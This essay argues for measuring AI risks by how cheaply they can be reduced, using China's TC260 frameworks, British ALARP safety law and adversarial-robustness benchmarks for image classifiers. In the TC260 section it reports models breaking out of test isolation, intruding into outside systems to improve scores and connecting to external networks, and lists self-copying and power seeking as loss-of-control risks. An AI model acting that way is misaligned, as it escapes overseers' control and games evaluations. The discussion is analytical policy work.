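# Graded alternatives to the inherent-versus-operational distinction for AI risk

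## What the inherent-versus-operational distinction says, and what would replace it

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often divide them into inherent and operational risks. They call a risk inherent if it follows from what AI is, so that no engineering would remove it. They usually include the opacity of large neural networks, whose inner workings even their designers cannot readily interpret. An operational risk comes from how companies and agencies build, deploy or run present systems, and better work could in principle remove it. An example is a chatbot that leaks customer records because somebody misconfigured a database.

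Classifying a danger as inherent or operational implies how to respond to it. If the danger is inherent, the sensible responses seem to be to accept it, restrict where people may use the technology, or do without the technology. If it is operational, somebody should fix it. Under a graded alternative, people would instead estimate how much a risk falls for each unit of engineering effort, money or capability given up to reduce it. This idea has no single author, and safety regulators, security researchers and forecasters have each worked with some version of it in their own fields.

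### The test of perfect engineering

The distinction usually rests on a thought experiment, stated or unstated. Suppose the engineering were perfect, with clean data, no bugs, a careful operator and an alert security team. Risks that would remain are inherent, and the rest are operational.

Perfect engineering would remove the risk from a misconfigured database. Other cases are harder to judge, because how much of the same risk remains depends on how freely the engineer may redesign the system. For example, if a language model invents facts and the engineer must keep a program that completes text from statistical patterns, some invention may remain however well the program is built. Much less would remain if the engineer could also attach a reference library or let the program decline to answer.

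Misuse raises a different problem for the test. A model that explains chemistry flawlessly can explain it to a poisoner too, and making the model more accurate increases this danger. On a plain reading of the test, misuse is therefore an inherent risk, although most people would blame the user. One can avoid this result by assuming that the perfect engineer also builds a filter that never mistakes a poisoner for a student, but the classification then depends entirely on that assumption.

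### China's framework as a written example

In September 2024, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body under the country's internet regulator, published a framework that uses a closely related distinction. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides AI risks into "AI's inherent safety risks" and "Safety risks in AI applications", lists thirteen under each heading, and proposes technical remedies for both.

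Explainability is the first entry on the list of inherent risks. Nobody can easily follow how deep-learning systems reach their outputs, so people struggle to predict errors, correct them quickly or hold anyone accountable for them. The proposed remedy is to keep improving explainability until developers can clearly explain a system's structure, reasoning and results. The list also includes robustness, because large, non-linear networks can perform badly when conditions change or somebody interferes with them. TC260 wants secure development standards that remove as many of these flaws "as possible", which makes the goal a matter of degree.

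One entry on the application list is that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 proposes tracing the end use of AI systems more closely and cutting features that people might abuse. A second entry is loss of control, which TC260 describes as AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. The closest remedy it proposes is efficient emergency controls on systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors.

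Some of TC260's classifications are surprising. It lists loss of control as an application risk, though people who think some AI risks are irremovable very often have that one in mind. Its inherent risks include errors by incapable annotators (the workers who label training data), which better training and pay would presumably reduce, and supply disruptions caused by other countries' export restrictions, which depend on foreign governments' decisions. TC260 seems to sort risks by whether they arise in the technology and its inputs or in its use, and to use "inherent" in version 1.0 without firmly claiming that the risks are permanent. It is unlikely to have written a chapter of remedies for risks it thought nothing could reduce. The remedies also cross the two categories, since the instruction to keep data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training appears among the measures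 against inherent risks, while the weapons entry itself is an application risk.

TC260 released version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes two main changes to the treatment of risk. The first is a third category, derivative risks, which covers the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 had all three categories, but the 2024 text has only two.) The second is a five-grade scale: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

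Unlike the binary, the five-step scale is graded, but it ranks risks only by severity. SESEC lists three criteria for the grades: the setting in which people use the system, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of use. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists the same three. These criteria bear on how bad a failure would be and how many people it would reach, but not on what a safeguard would cost or how much it would reduce the risk. Two risks could both be graded "major" even if one cost a hundred times as much to halve as the other, so a regulator who knew only the grades would not know which to work on first.

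The omission could have practical effects, even though the framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for categorising and grading AI risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in an interview for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against the next version whether or not it is law.

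The next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), uses stronger language about inherent risk. The committee now holds that AI's models, algorithms, data and computing facilities unavoidably contain technical flaws or weaknesses. It attributes hallucination, the production of false content, to the fact that a model fits a complex world from limited data, and that judgement based on statistics cannot be absolutely reliable. That reason comes close to the test of perfect engineering. Yet the list of inherent risks also includes a developer's failure to keep records of its training data, and it still includes foreign export controls. The framework still grades risk by the setting, the level of intelligence and the scale of use.

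The headings in Version 3.0 also give little help in classifying a new kind of incident. Under inherent risks, TC260 describes models that broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to improve their test scores. Under application risks, it describes advanced models that got past the limits of their test environments and connected to external networks. It classes escape from human control, which such incidents might lead to, as a derivative risk. A safety team looking for guidance on break-outs would therefore have to check all three headings.

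Officials do not always speak in absolutes, either. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports a press conference by Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that guides TC260's work on the framework. In the newspaper's paraphrase, she called the inherent vulnerability of AI difficult to eliminate. Unlike "unavoidable", which only describes whether a risk can reach zero, "difficult" allows for degrees and raises the question of how much effort elimination would take.

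### Irremovable, or ordinary?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the strong form of the claim that AI risk is inherent. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) draws on impossibility results from mathematics and computer science to argue that people will never be able to fully explain, predict or control an AI far more capable than themselves. Some official bodies make narrower claims of the same type. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, treats prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are inserted into a model's input, as inherent in language models.

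Impossibility results are useful, but we should be careful about what they rule out. For example, computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what an arbitrary program will do. Because the theorem is about all programs taken together, an engineer can still pick a particular program that she can check, though it may be less capable. And a proof that some risk must remain usually doesn't show whether that risk is one failure in ten or one in ten billion.

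A defender of Yampolskiy's position could reasonably reply that if a single failure could be the last one, even a small remaining risk may be intolerable because it recurs every year. A constant 1% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century. This is a serious objection to treating small risks as solved, but it is still an argument about the size of the risk. At 0.01% a year, the chance over a century is about 1%, and most people would regard those two futures very differently, even though the risk is "irremovable" in both.

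The opposite camp presumes that AI resembles earlier technologies. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) describes advice that Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci gave to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Congress had told to write a voluntary risk framework for AI. They proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend those of other technologies, unless somebody proves otherwise. Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, points out that courts already have liability rules for automated systems and that credit scoring raised questions of racial bias long before lenders used AI. He would rather extend existing frameworks than create a separate one for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).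 They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to keep control of it by largely familiar means.

The Stanford article also describes the main difficulty for this view. Ordinary cybersecurity works by cataloguing vulnerabilities, rating their severity and patching them. But a machine-learning model may have no faulty line of code to patch, because the weakness can lie in how the model learned its task. An attacker who understands the model can fool it with slightly distorted data. Grotto and his colleagues accept that AI brings some new problems, which the word "rebuttable" allows for, and they want to start by finding where existing frameworks fall short.

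People on both sides of this disagreement can accept that AI risk may never reach zero, since continuity with older technology does not imply that it will. Cars still kill people after a century of engineering, and so do electricity and medicine. Yet nobody treats road deaths as inherent and therefore beyond help, or waits for proof that they could be eliminated before paying for seat belts. If AI is an ordinary technology, its risks probably can't be fully eliminated either, and the useful thing to know about each one is how much money and effort it would take to reduce it. Pessimists need that information too, if only to show that reducing the risk would take more than anyone could manage.

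### The risk-reduction curve

A risk-reduction curve puts the question in a form that could be answered with numbers. It plots the residual risk R(e), which is the risk that remains after somebody has spent an amount e on reducing it. R might be the probability of a specified event within a year, or the share of attacks that succeed. The figures are meaningful only if whoever draws the curve specifies the event, the period and the system.

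Three properties of the curve do most of the work. The floor, F, is the level that R(e) approaches however much anyone spends. The slope is the amount of risk that the next unit of spending removes, starting from the present position. The halving cost, h, is the spending that cuts a risk in half or, where there is a floor, cuts the part above the floor in half. In the simplest case h never changes, and then

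R(e) = F + (R(0) − F) × 2^(−e/h)

where R(0) is the risk before any spending. With a constant halving cost, the slope at any moment is about 0.69 × (R(e) − F) / h, so each further million buys less than the one before. Real risks need not behave so neatly. The cheap fixes may run out, in which case the halving cost climbs. A single discovery may produce a sudden drop. And an attacker who studies the defence can push the whole curve back up, so a curve holds only against stated threats.

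The inherent-versus-operational distinction depends only on whether F, the floor of this curve, is zero, and not on the curve's starting level, slope or halving cost. Evidence can hardly settle whether F is zero, because no finite run of tests could distinguish a floor of zero from a floor of one in a trillion. A claim that F is exactly zero, or that it is not, therefore has to rest on an argument about the system.

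Auditors use "inherent risk" differently from AI researchers. To auditors, it means the risk of an error before anyone applies controls, and "residual risk" is what remains afterward. The auditor's inherent risk is R(0), at the far left of the curve, while in the AI debate the term refers to the floor, at the far right. A bank's risk officer and an AI researcher could therefore agree that a system has "high inherent risk" when one means R(0) and the other means the floor.

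Reducing a risk can take effort, money or capability. Effort means the hours of engineers and security testers, and sometimes computing time. Money can often stand in for effort, since staff are paid salaries. Capability is a different kind of loss, which occurs when a filter refuses harmless requests, extra checks slow a system down, or developers leave out a useful function because it is also dangerous. People in the field call this loss a safety tax. TC260's remedies in version 1.0 involve all three, without estimates of how much of each they would take: research into explainability takes effort, secure computing platforms cost money, and cutting features that people might abuse reduces capability.

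The choice of unit can change the floor. Money has no natural limit, so a curve in dollars may flatten out above zero forever. But a developer can give up all of a system's capability by switching it off, and a system that nobody runs (and nobody else has copied) harms no one. Almost every risk from a particular system therefore has a floor of zero when the curve is measured in capability. "Inherent" then means something like "present for as long as the system stays useful", which is reasonable to care about, but usefulness is also a matter of degree.

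### Two invented risks

In an invented example, risks A and B both start at 20%. Risk A has a floor of 2%, and every $10 million spent halves the part above the floor. Risk B has no floor, and every $100 million spent halves it. Under the test of perfect engineering, A is inherent and B is operational, and someone who knew only these labels would probably put the money into B.

Suppose a developer spends $30 million on each. A's risk starts 18 percentage points above its floor. Three halvings reduce that gap to 9, then 4.5, then 2.25 points, and adding back the 2-point floor gives a risk of 4.25%. For B, $30 million buys only three-tenths of a halving, which multiplies the risk by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, and leaves it at about 16.2%.

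| Spent on each risk | Risk A ("inherent") | Risk B ("operational") |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| $10 million | 11% | 18.7% |
| $30 million | 4.25% | 16.2% |
| $100 million | 2.02% | 10% |
| $300 million | 2.00% | 2.5% |
| $400 million | 2.00% | 1.25% |

So the "inherent" risk, A, is much cheaper to reduce at first. Initially, a million dollars lowers A by about 1.25 percentage points and B by about 0.14, a ninefold difference. B does not fall below A until the developer has spent about $332 million on each. But A soon nears its floor and loses this advantage, so deciding how to divide a budget between A and B is a separate problem from finding which is cheaper to reduce at first.

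The numbers were chosen to produce this result. With the halving costs swapped, the binary would have pointed to the right risk. Real inherent risks may tend to cost more to halve, but somebody would have to check that risk by risk, because the label doesn't establish it.

The floor is decisive only when people need a risk below it. Wang made a version of this point when she said that AI's technical flaws hold back its use where requirements are strict and tolerance for error is low. Suppose a hospital will accept a risk of no more than 1%. B reaches that level after about $432 million of spending, but A never does, so the hospital must either change A's design or do without it. If the hospital can accept 5%, A gets there for less than $26 million, while B needs $200 million.

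## British safety law: weighing each further reduction in risk against its cost

For decades, British employers have had to compare the risk in their workplaces with the cost of reducing it further. The leading case concerns a death in a coal mine.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. The side was very hard fireclay and had no timber or lining supporting it. The cause was a hidden defect called a glassy slant, a slippery surface that doesn't bind to the material next to it. The glassy slant in this case was a fossilised tree.

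Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. The owner's only defence was to prove that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The National Coal Board argued that the roadway had looked firm, and that a duty to support it would extend to every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

The Court of Appeal rejected this all-or-nothing argument in 1949. Only some roadways needed support, and the Board had not worked out which. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident, an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner can leave a measure out only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the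 sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker held that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

The main statute today is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces it and relies heavily on Edwards. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case and predates the Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on the test and have the final say on whether an employer has met it.

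### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the 1974 Act, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers more often speak of making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE applies the same tests under both phrases. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to keep five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

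Inspectors seldom need to do calculations. They usually compare an employer's precautions with good practice, the controls that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussions with employers, trade unions and others. They work from first principles when a situation is complex or a technology is too new to have any good practice. Even then, they may be able to decide by common sense if a measure is cheap and removes a lot of risk, or is very expensive and removes little.

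For the remaining cases, HSE has set out how to compare risk and cost. The comparison starts from the present situation, so an inspector is in effect looking at the slope of the risk-reduction curve at that point. The employer can count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, including lost output if, for example, a new guard slows a machine down, but must subtract any savings. It cannot argue that it is unable to afford the measure, because HSE holds large and small firms to the same standard.

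ALARP deliberately favours safety. An employer must adopt a measure unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis passes a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb. HSE traces these to its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which allowed costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For members of the public, the multiple was two where the risk was low and ten where it was high.

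### Fixed limits at both ends

Some risks are too high for employers to justify by showing that reducing them would cost too much. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks, from highest to lowest, into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. The line between unacceptable and tolerable is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The line between tolerable and broadly acceptable is 1 in a million a year for both groups.

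Above the upper line, HSE would rule out an activity unless somebody can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it, and a cost-benefit analysis can't justify the risk. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Below the lower line, HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions in risk, although the employer must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

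HSE also proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a political judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the dangers there, and ministers judged the risk after improvements to be just tolerable.

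HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the annual death rate in agriculture, forestry and related work was about 1 in 13,000, far below the limit for workers. In practice, most decisions therefore depend on the graded comparison in the middle. HSE has since archived its 2001 guidelines for inspectors while it reviews them, but says it does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

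British safety law has something close to a category of inherent risk. HSE describes a few activities as so dangerous, and so inherently difficult to control, that nobody could be confident any precaution would work. One is the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967. Yet the ban is kept for comparative reasons, namely that alternatives exist and that the effort needed to control the risk would be disproportionate.

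### A worked example

Suppose 20 workers at a plant each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, and a new safety system would reduce it to 1 in 100,000 for the 25 years the plant will run. Each worker's annual risk falls by 0.00009. Multiplying by 20 workers and 25 years gives 0.045 expected deaths prevented, or roughly one death for every 22 plants that install the system.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently values preventing a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the human loss and the rest is for financial costs such as lost production. The benefit of the safety system is therefore 0.045 × £2,264,000, or £101,880. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer should be willing to pay up to £305,640. If the system costs £200,000, the employer must install it, even though that is about twice its value in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

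The same tenfold improvement justifies much less spending once the risk is low:

| Annual risk of death per worker | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit | Most the employer should pay (factor of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 | £1,018,800 | £3,056,400 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.045 | £101,880 | £305,640 |
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 0.0045 | £10,188 | £30,564 |

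These calculations leave out injuries and the timing of the benefits. HSE allows employers to discount future safety benefits by 1.5% a year, which would lower the limit in the middle row to about £253,000. Uncertainty has the opposite effect. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the ratio of costs to benefits exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that, the employer has not made a compelling case for refusing the measure, unless its calculation already uses the extreme values of the inputs. An employer might therefore still have to pay for a measure that costs £400,000.

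We can also apply the rule to a curve with a constant halving cost, say £50,000 for each halving of the workers' risk. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the first halving justifies spending £169,800, the second £84,900 and the third £42,450. An employer who considers the halvings one at a time would buy two and stop at a risk of 1 in 40,000. But HSE wants employers to compare every option with the present situation and choose the one with the lowest residual risk that passes the test. On a literal reading, a package of six halvings passes, because it costs £300,000 and justifies about £334,000, and it leaves a risk of only 1 in 640,000. The way an employer bundles its measures can therefore make a large difference. Neither calculation requires knowing whether the risk could ever reach zero.

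Even a disaster that would kill many people can justify little spending on prevention if it is rare enough. HSE's checklist considers a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At the checklist's older values, from 2003, eliminating this risk for 25 years is worth £9,283. A disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to about £93,000. If the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £9.3 million with the same factor. The limit therefore depends heavily on the estimated frequency, which usually comes from the company that would have to pay.

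### Applying the rule to AI

This law already requires employers who use AI to identify and manage the risks it creates in their workplaces, as HSE (2026) noted in the minutes of a January board meeting. It is less clear whether a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could use the same rule to decide how much to spend on making a model safer. The developer would need a list of available measures, the cost of each, and an estimate of the risk with and without it.

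In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest that ALARP could help. They work at the University of York on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers will never design out some AI risks entirely, just as a nuclear plant always has some chance of a radiological spill. In their view, developers should document what they have done about these residual risks, then either accept what is left or commit more resources.

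Their example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data are too vast for the developer to remove everything relevant, so it first trains the model on human feedback. Because this works imperfectly, the developer then adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The example shows the order in which a developer might take these steps, but not what each one costs or how much risk it removes, so an inspector could not yet use it to judge whether a third step would be reasonably practicable.

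Listing the measures is probably the easiest part. For major chemical hazards, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, advised operators to ask what more they could do to reduce the risks and why they had not done it. AI developers could answer the first question with a long list of safeguards. To answer the second, they would have to change how they usually argue for safety, because a test that finds nothing dangerous doesn't explain why they left out an affordable safeguard. Feakins and colleagues complain that existing AI safety cases mostly rest on such tests at the time of release, whereas aircraft manufacturers rely on decisions made throughout design and use tests as one step among many.

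The costs are knowable in principle, although HSE's rules would leave out part of the safety tax. The rules let an employer count its own lost output, but not losses that fall on other people. If a filter wrongly refuses a student's chemistry question, the developer could count any lost subscription, but not the student's wasted afternoon. Safeguards therefore seem less burdensome to society than they are. A regulator who adapted the rule to AI would have to decide whether this was a welcome bias towards safety or a mistake.

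Estimating the risk is much harder. Frontier AI has no long record of catastrophic failures to calculate a yearly rate from, and developers change their models too often for old records to be much use. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on systems this complex and uncertain, and they note that the vast majority of analyses in AI safety cases are qualitative. Tests can measure how often a model misbehaves when provoked, but converting that rate into expected deaths a year requires assumptions about who will attack the model, how often, and what they could do with its help.

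A lack of disasters doesn't by itself rule the method out. HSE first published its tolerability framework for nuclear power stations, where major accidents are also rare. When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE's procedure is for assessors to assume that it will happen and concentrate on its consequences. This is a reasonable precaution, but it removes the comparison that makes ALARP graded. Once assessors assume that a weapon attack will happen, a safeguard that halves its probability appears to achieve nothing, and only measures that limit the damage appear to help.

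Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty because a developer can stop when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. I doubt that ALARP does so on its own, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. The developer would have to either put a finite value on the catastrophe or accept a fixed limit on its probability.

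HSE's limit for multiple deaths suggests how strict such a limit could be. The withdrawn chemical guidance extends it on the assumption that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which would make an accident killing 1,000 people intolerable at more than 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and different industries need not have the same limits, according to an earlier document on nuclear risk that ONR, the nuclear regulator, publishes. Somebody would have to set a separate limit for AI, such as a proposed ceiling of 1% a month for AI companies.

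AI also lacks the settled good practice that inspectors rely on for most of their decisions. Feakins and colleagues regard the lack of established standards, from which developers could derive specific safety requirements, as one of the largest obstacles to AI safety cases. Experience on the railways suggests that standards alone would not be enough. In a 2025 review, the rail regulator, ORR, found that companies tested reasonable practicability inconsistently, even though the industry is old and has long accident records. A year later, ORR reported that the Rail Safety and Standards Board had updated its cost-benefit guidance and launched a training course.

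Developers could use part of the method before anyone has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk. Suppose one safeguard would remove half of a particular danger for £1 million, and another would remove 90% of it for £5 million. If tests measure these proportions accurately, the developer can tell that the first safeguard removes more of the danger per million pounds (50% against 18%), whether the danger kills one person a year or a thousand. It needs the yearly risk to decide whether the more expensive safeguard is worth having as well.

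## Image classifiers: the longest record of measured robustness

Researchers have measured robustness longest in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as cats and trucks. More than a decade ago, they discovered that changes people hardly notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. They call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they have since tested hundreds of defended classifiers against such pictures.

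### How to read the leaderboard

Much of the testing uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 unaltered test photographs that it labels correctly. In the standard attack, the attacker may change each number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This perturbation limit, written 8/255, is about 3% of the full range.

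Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the classifier labels correctly however an attacker alters them within the limit. Nobody can try every alteration, so testers run strong attack programs and count the photographs still labeled correctly. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out that the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because somebody may find a stronger attack.

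The public leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks defences by robust accuracy, which is their accuracy under a fixed set of four attack programs called AutoAttack. The late 2020 edition included an ordinary classifier with no defence, which had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of zero. If we take residual risk to be 100% minus robust accuracy, the risk-reduction curve starts at 100% with this classifier.

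The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, a program searches for the permitted change to each picture that would most increase the network's error, and the network then learns to label the altered picture correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that this search makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

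### Defences that collapsed under better attacks

Researchers proposed many other defences, and some of them gave almost no protection. The same 2020 leaderboard lists four with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, two of which had appeared at leading conferences. All four labelled about nine in ten unaltered photographs correctly, so their everyday performance would not have revealed the weakness.

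Defences like these can look strong because many attacks follow the network's gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A defence can scramble this signal without making the network any harder to fool. The attack then fails and the defender records a success, although a different search would still have found an image that the network misclassifies.

An adaptive attack is meant to prevent this mistake. The attacker studies how the defence works, then designs a search to get around it. AutoAttack automates part of this process by combining complementary attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found that the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

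*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports two more recent examples. One training method scored 51.31% against a common attack but only 42.43% against AutoAttack. Another, which used a quick one-step attack during training, reached 84.89% accuracy on clean images but had no robustness at the 8/255 limit. The same method scored 61.58% at half that limit, so a test at only the lower limit would have missed the failure.

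In these cases, the residual risk had always been high, and the first measurements put the curve far too low. A developer who trusted them would have adopted a defence and still faced close to 100% risk.

The leaderboard's current figures could also overstate robustness. RobustBench notes that fully adaptive tests are slow and impossible to standardise, so it relies on AutoAttack, restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites people to submit stronger attacks. The 2020 edition offers some reassurance, because another attack had beaten AutoAttack on several of the leading models, but never by more than 0.06 percentage points.

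### The record since 2018

The earliest defence in the table below is Aleksander Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. TRADES, from 2019, is a version of it that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The clean accuracies for 2023 come from a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
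|---|---|---|---|
| – | No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data | 93.68% | 73.71% |
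| 2024 | Adjustment after training | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The residual risk therefore fell from 100% to 56% with the first of these defences, to 34% by late 2020 and to 25% by 2024. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries, but by only about 9 in the following four years. In 2020, extra data raised the same network design's score from 57.14% to 65.87%.

Few of these entries include a figure for training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that their 2024 run, which reached 73.71%, used more than 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

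In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024. He also measured the safety tax, which the leaderboard leaves out. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the most robust classifier labels 93.6% correctly. The robust classifier is therefore 5.9 points less accurate and makes almost thirteen times as many mistakes. Bunzel also compared 96 defended models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points.

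Whether the defence is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often anyone attacks. Suppose the ordinary classifier fails on every attacked picture and all mistakes are equally bad. The most robust classifier then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures it classifies. A photo-sorting app would be better off without the defence. For a security camera, where a mistake under attack does more harm than an ordinary one, the threshold would be lower.

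### Proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable

Some theorists have argued that no classifier, however well trained, can avoid adversarial examples. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats a picture made of n numbers as a point in an n-dimensional cube. When n is in the thousands, almost every point in the cube lies close to any region that fills a reasonable share of it. So if a classifier labels such a region "dog", most pictures of cats must be near a picture that it calls a dog.

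The theorem requires that the pictures not be too concentrated in one part of the cube. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes similar theorems that measure regions as if every point were equally likely. But most points in the cube look like television static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 photographs in one class vary along only about 10 to 20 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Real photographs may well be too concentrated for us to learn much about them from the theorem.

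The type of limit matters too. The theorem works when the limit applies to the total (Euclidean) size of the change, which lets an attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. The leaderboard instead limits the change to each number in the picture separately. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that, under this kind of limit, their bound for the cube no longer guarantees any adversarial examples when pictures are large. The best-known proof of inevitability therefore doesn't establish a minimum level of vulnerability for the leaderboard, which is the best-known test.

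In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) reach a more graded conclusion. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, and proved that if a network misclassifies even a small fraction of points, most points lie close to a misclassified one. Reducing that fraction would move the misclassified points further away. They add that similar results for other datasets would not make defence impossible, but defence would require models that generalise better.

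### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) make a different claim about what is inherent. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they prove that a classifier in a simple setting has to give up some clean accuracy to become robust.

A version of their example in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) shows why. Each item has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that matches the label 90% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, which are mostly noise. Each has an average value of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 54% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 almost always matches it, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on them.

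If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2, the weak features lean 0.1 the wrong way, and the accuracy of a classifier that averages them falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the shift can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. The robust classifier is therefore nearly ten points less accurate than the other when there is no attack.

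The loss in accuracy comes entirely from the assumption that the strong feature is right 90% of the time. If it were right 99% of the time, robustness would lower accuracy by one point. The proof shows that a trade-off can exist, but we can only learn its size for photographs by measuring it.

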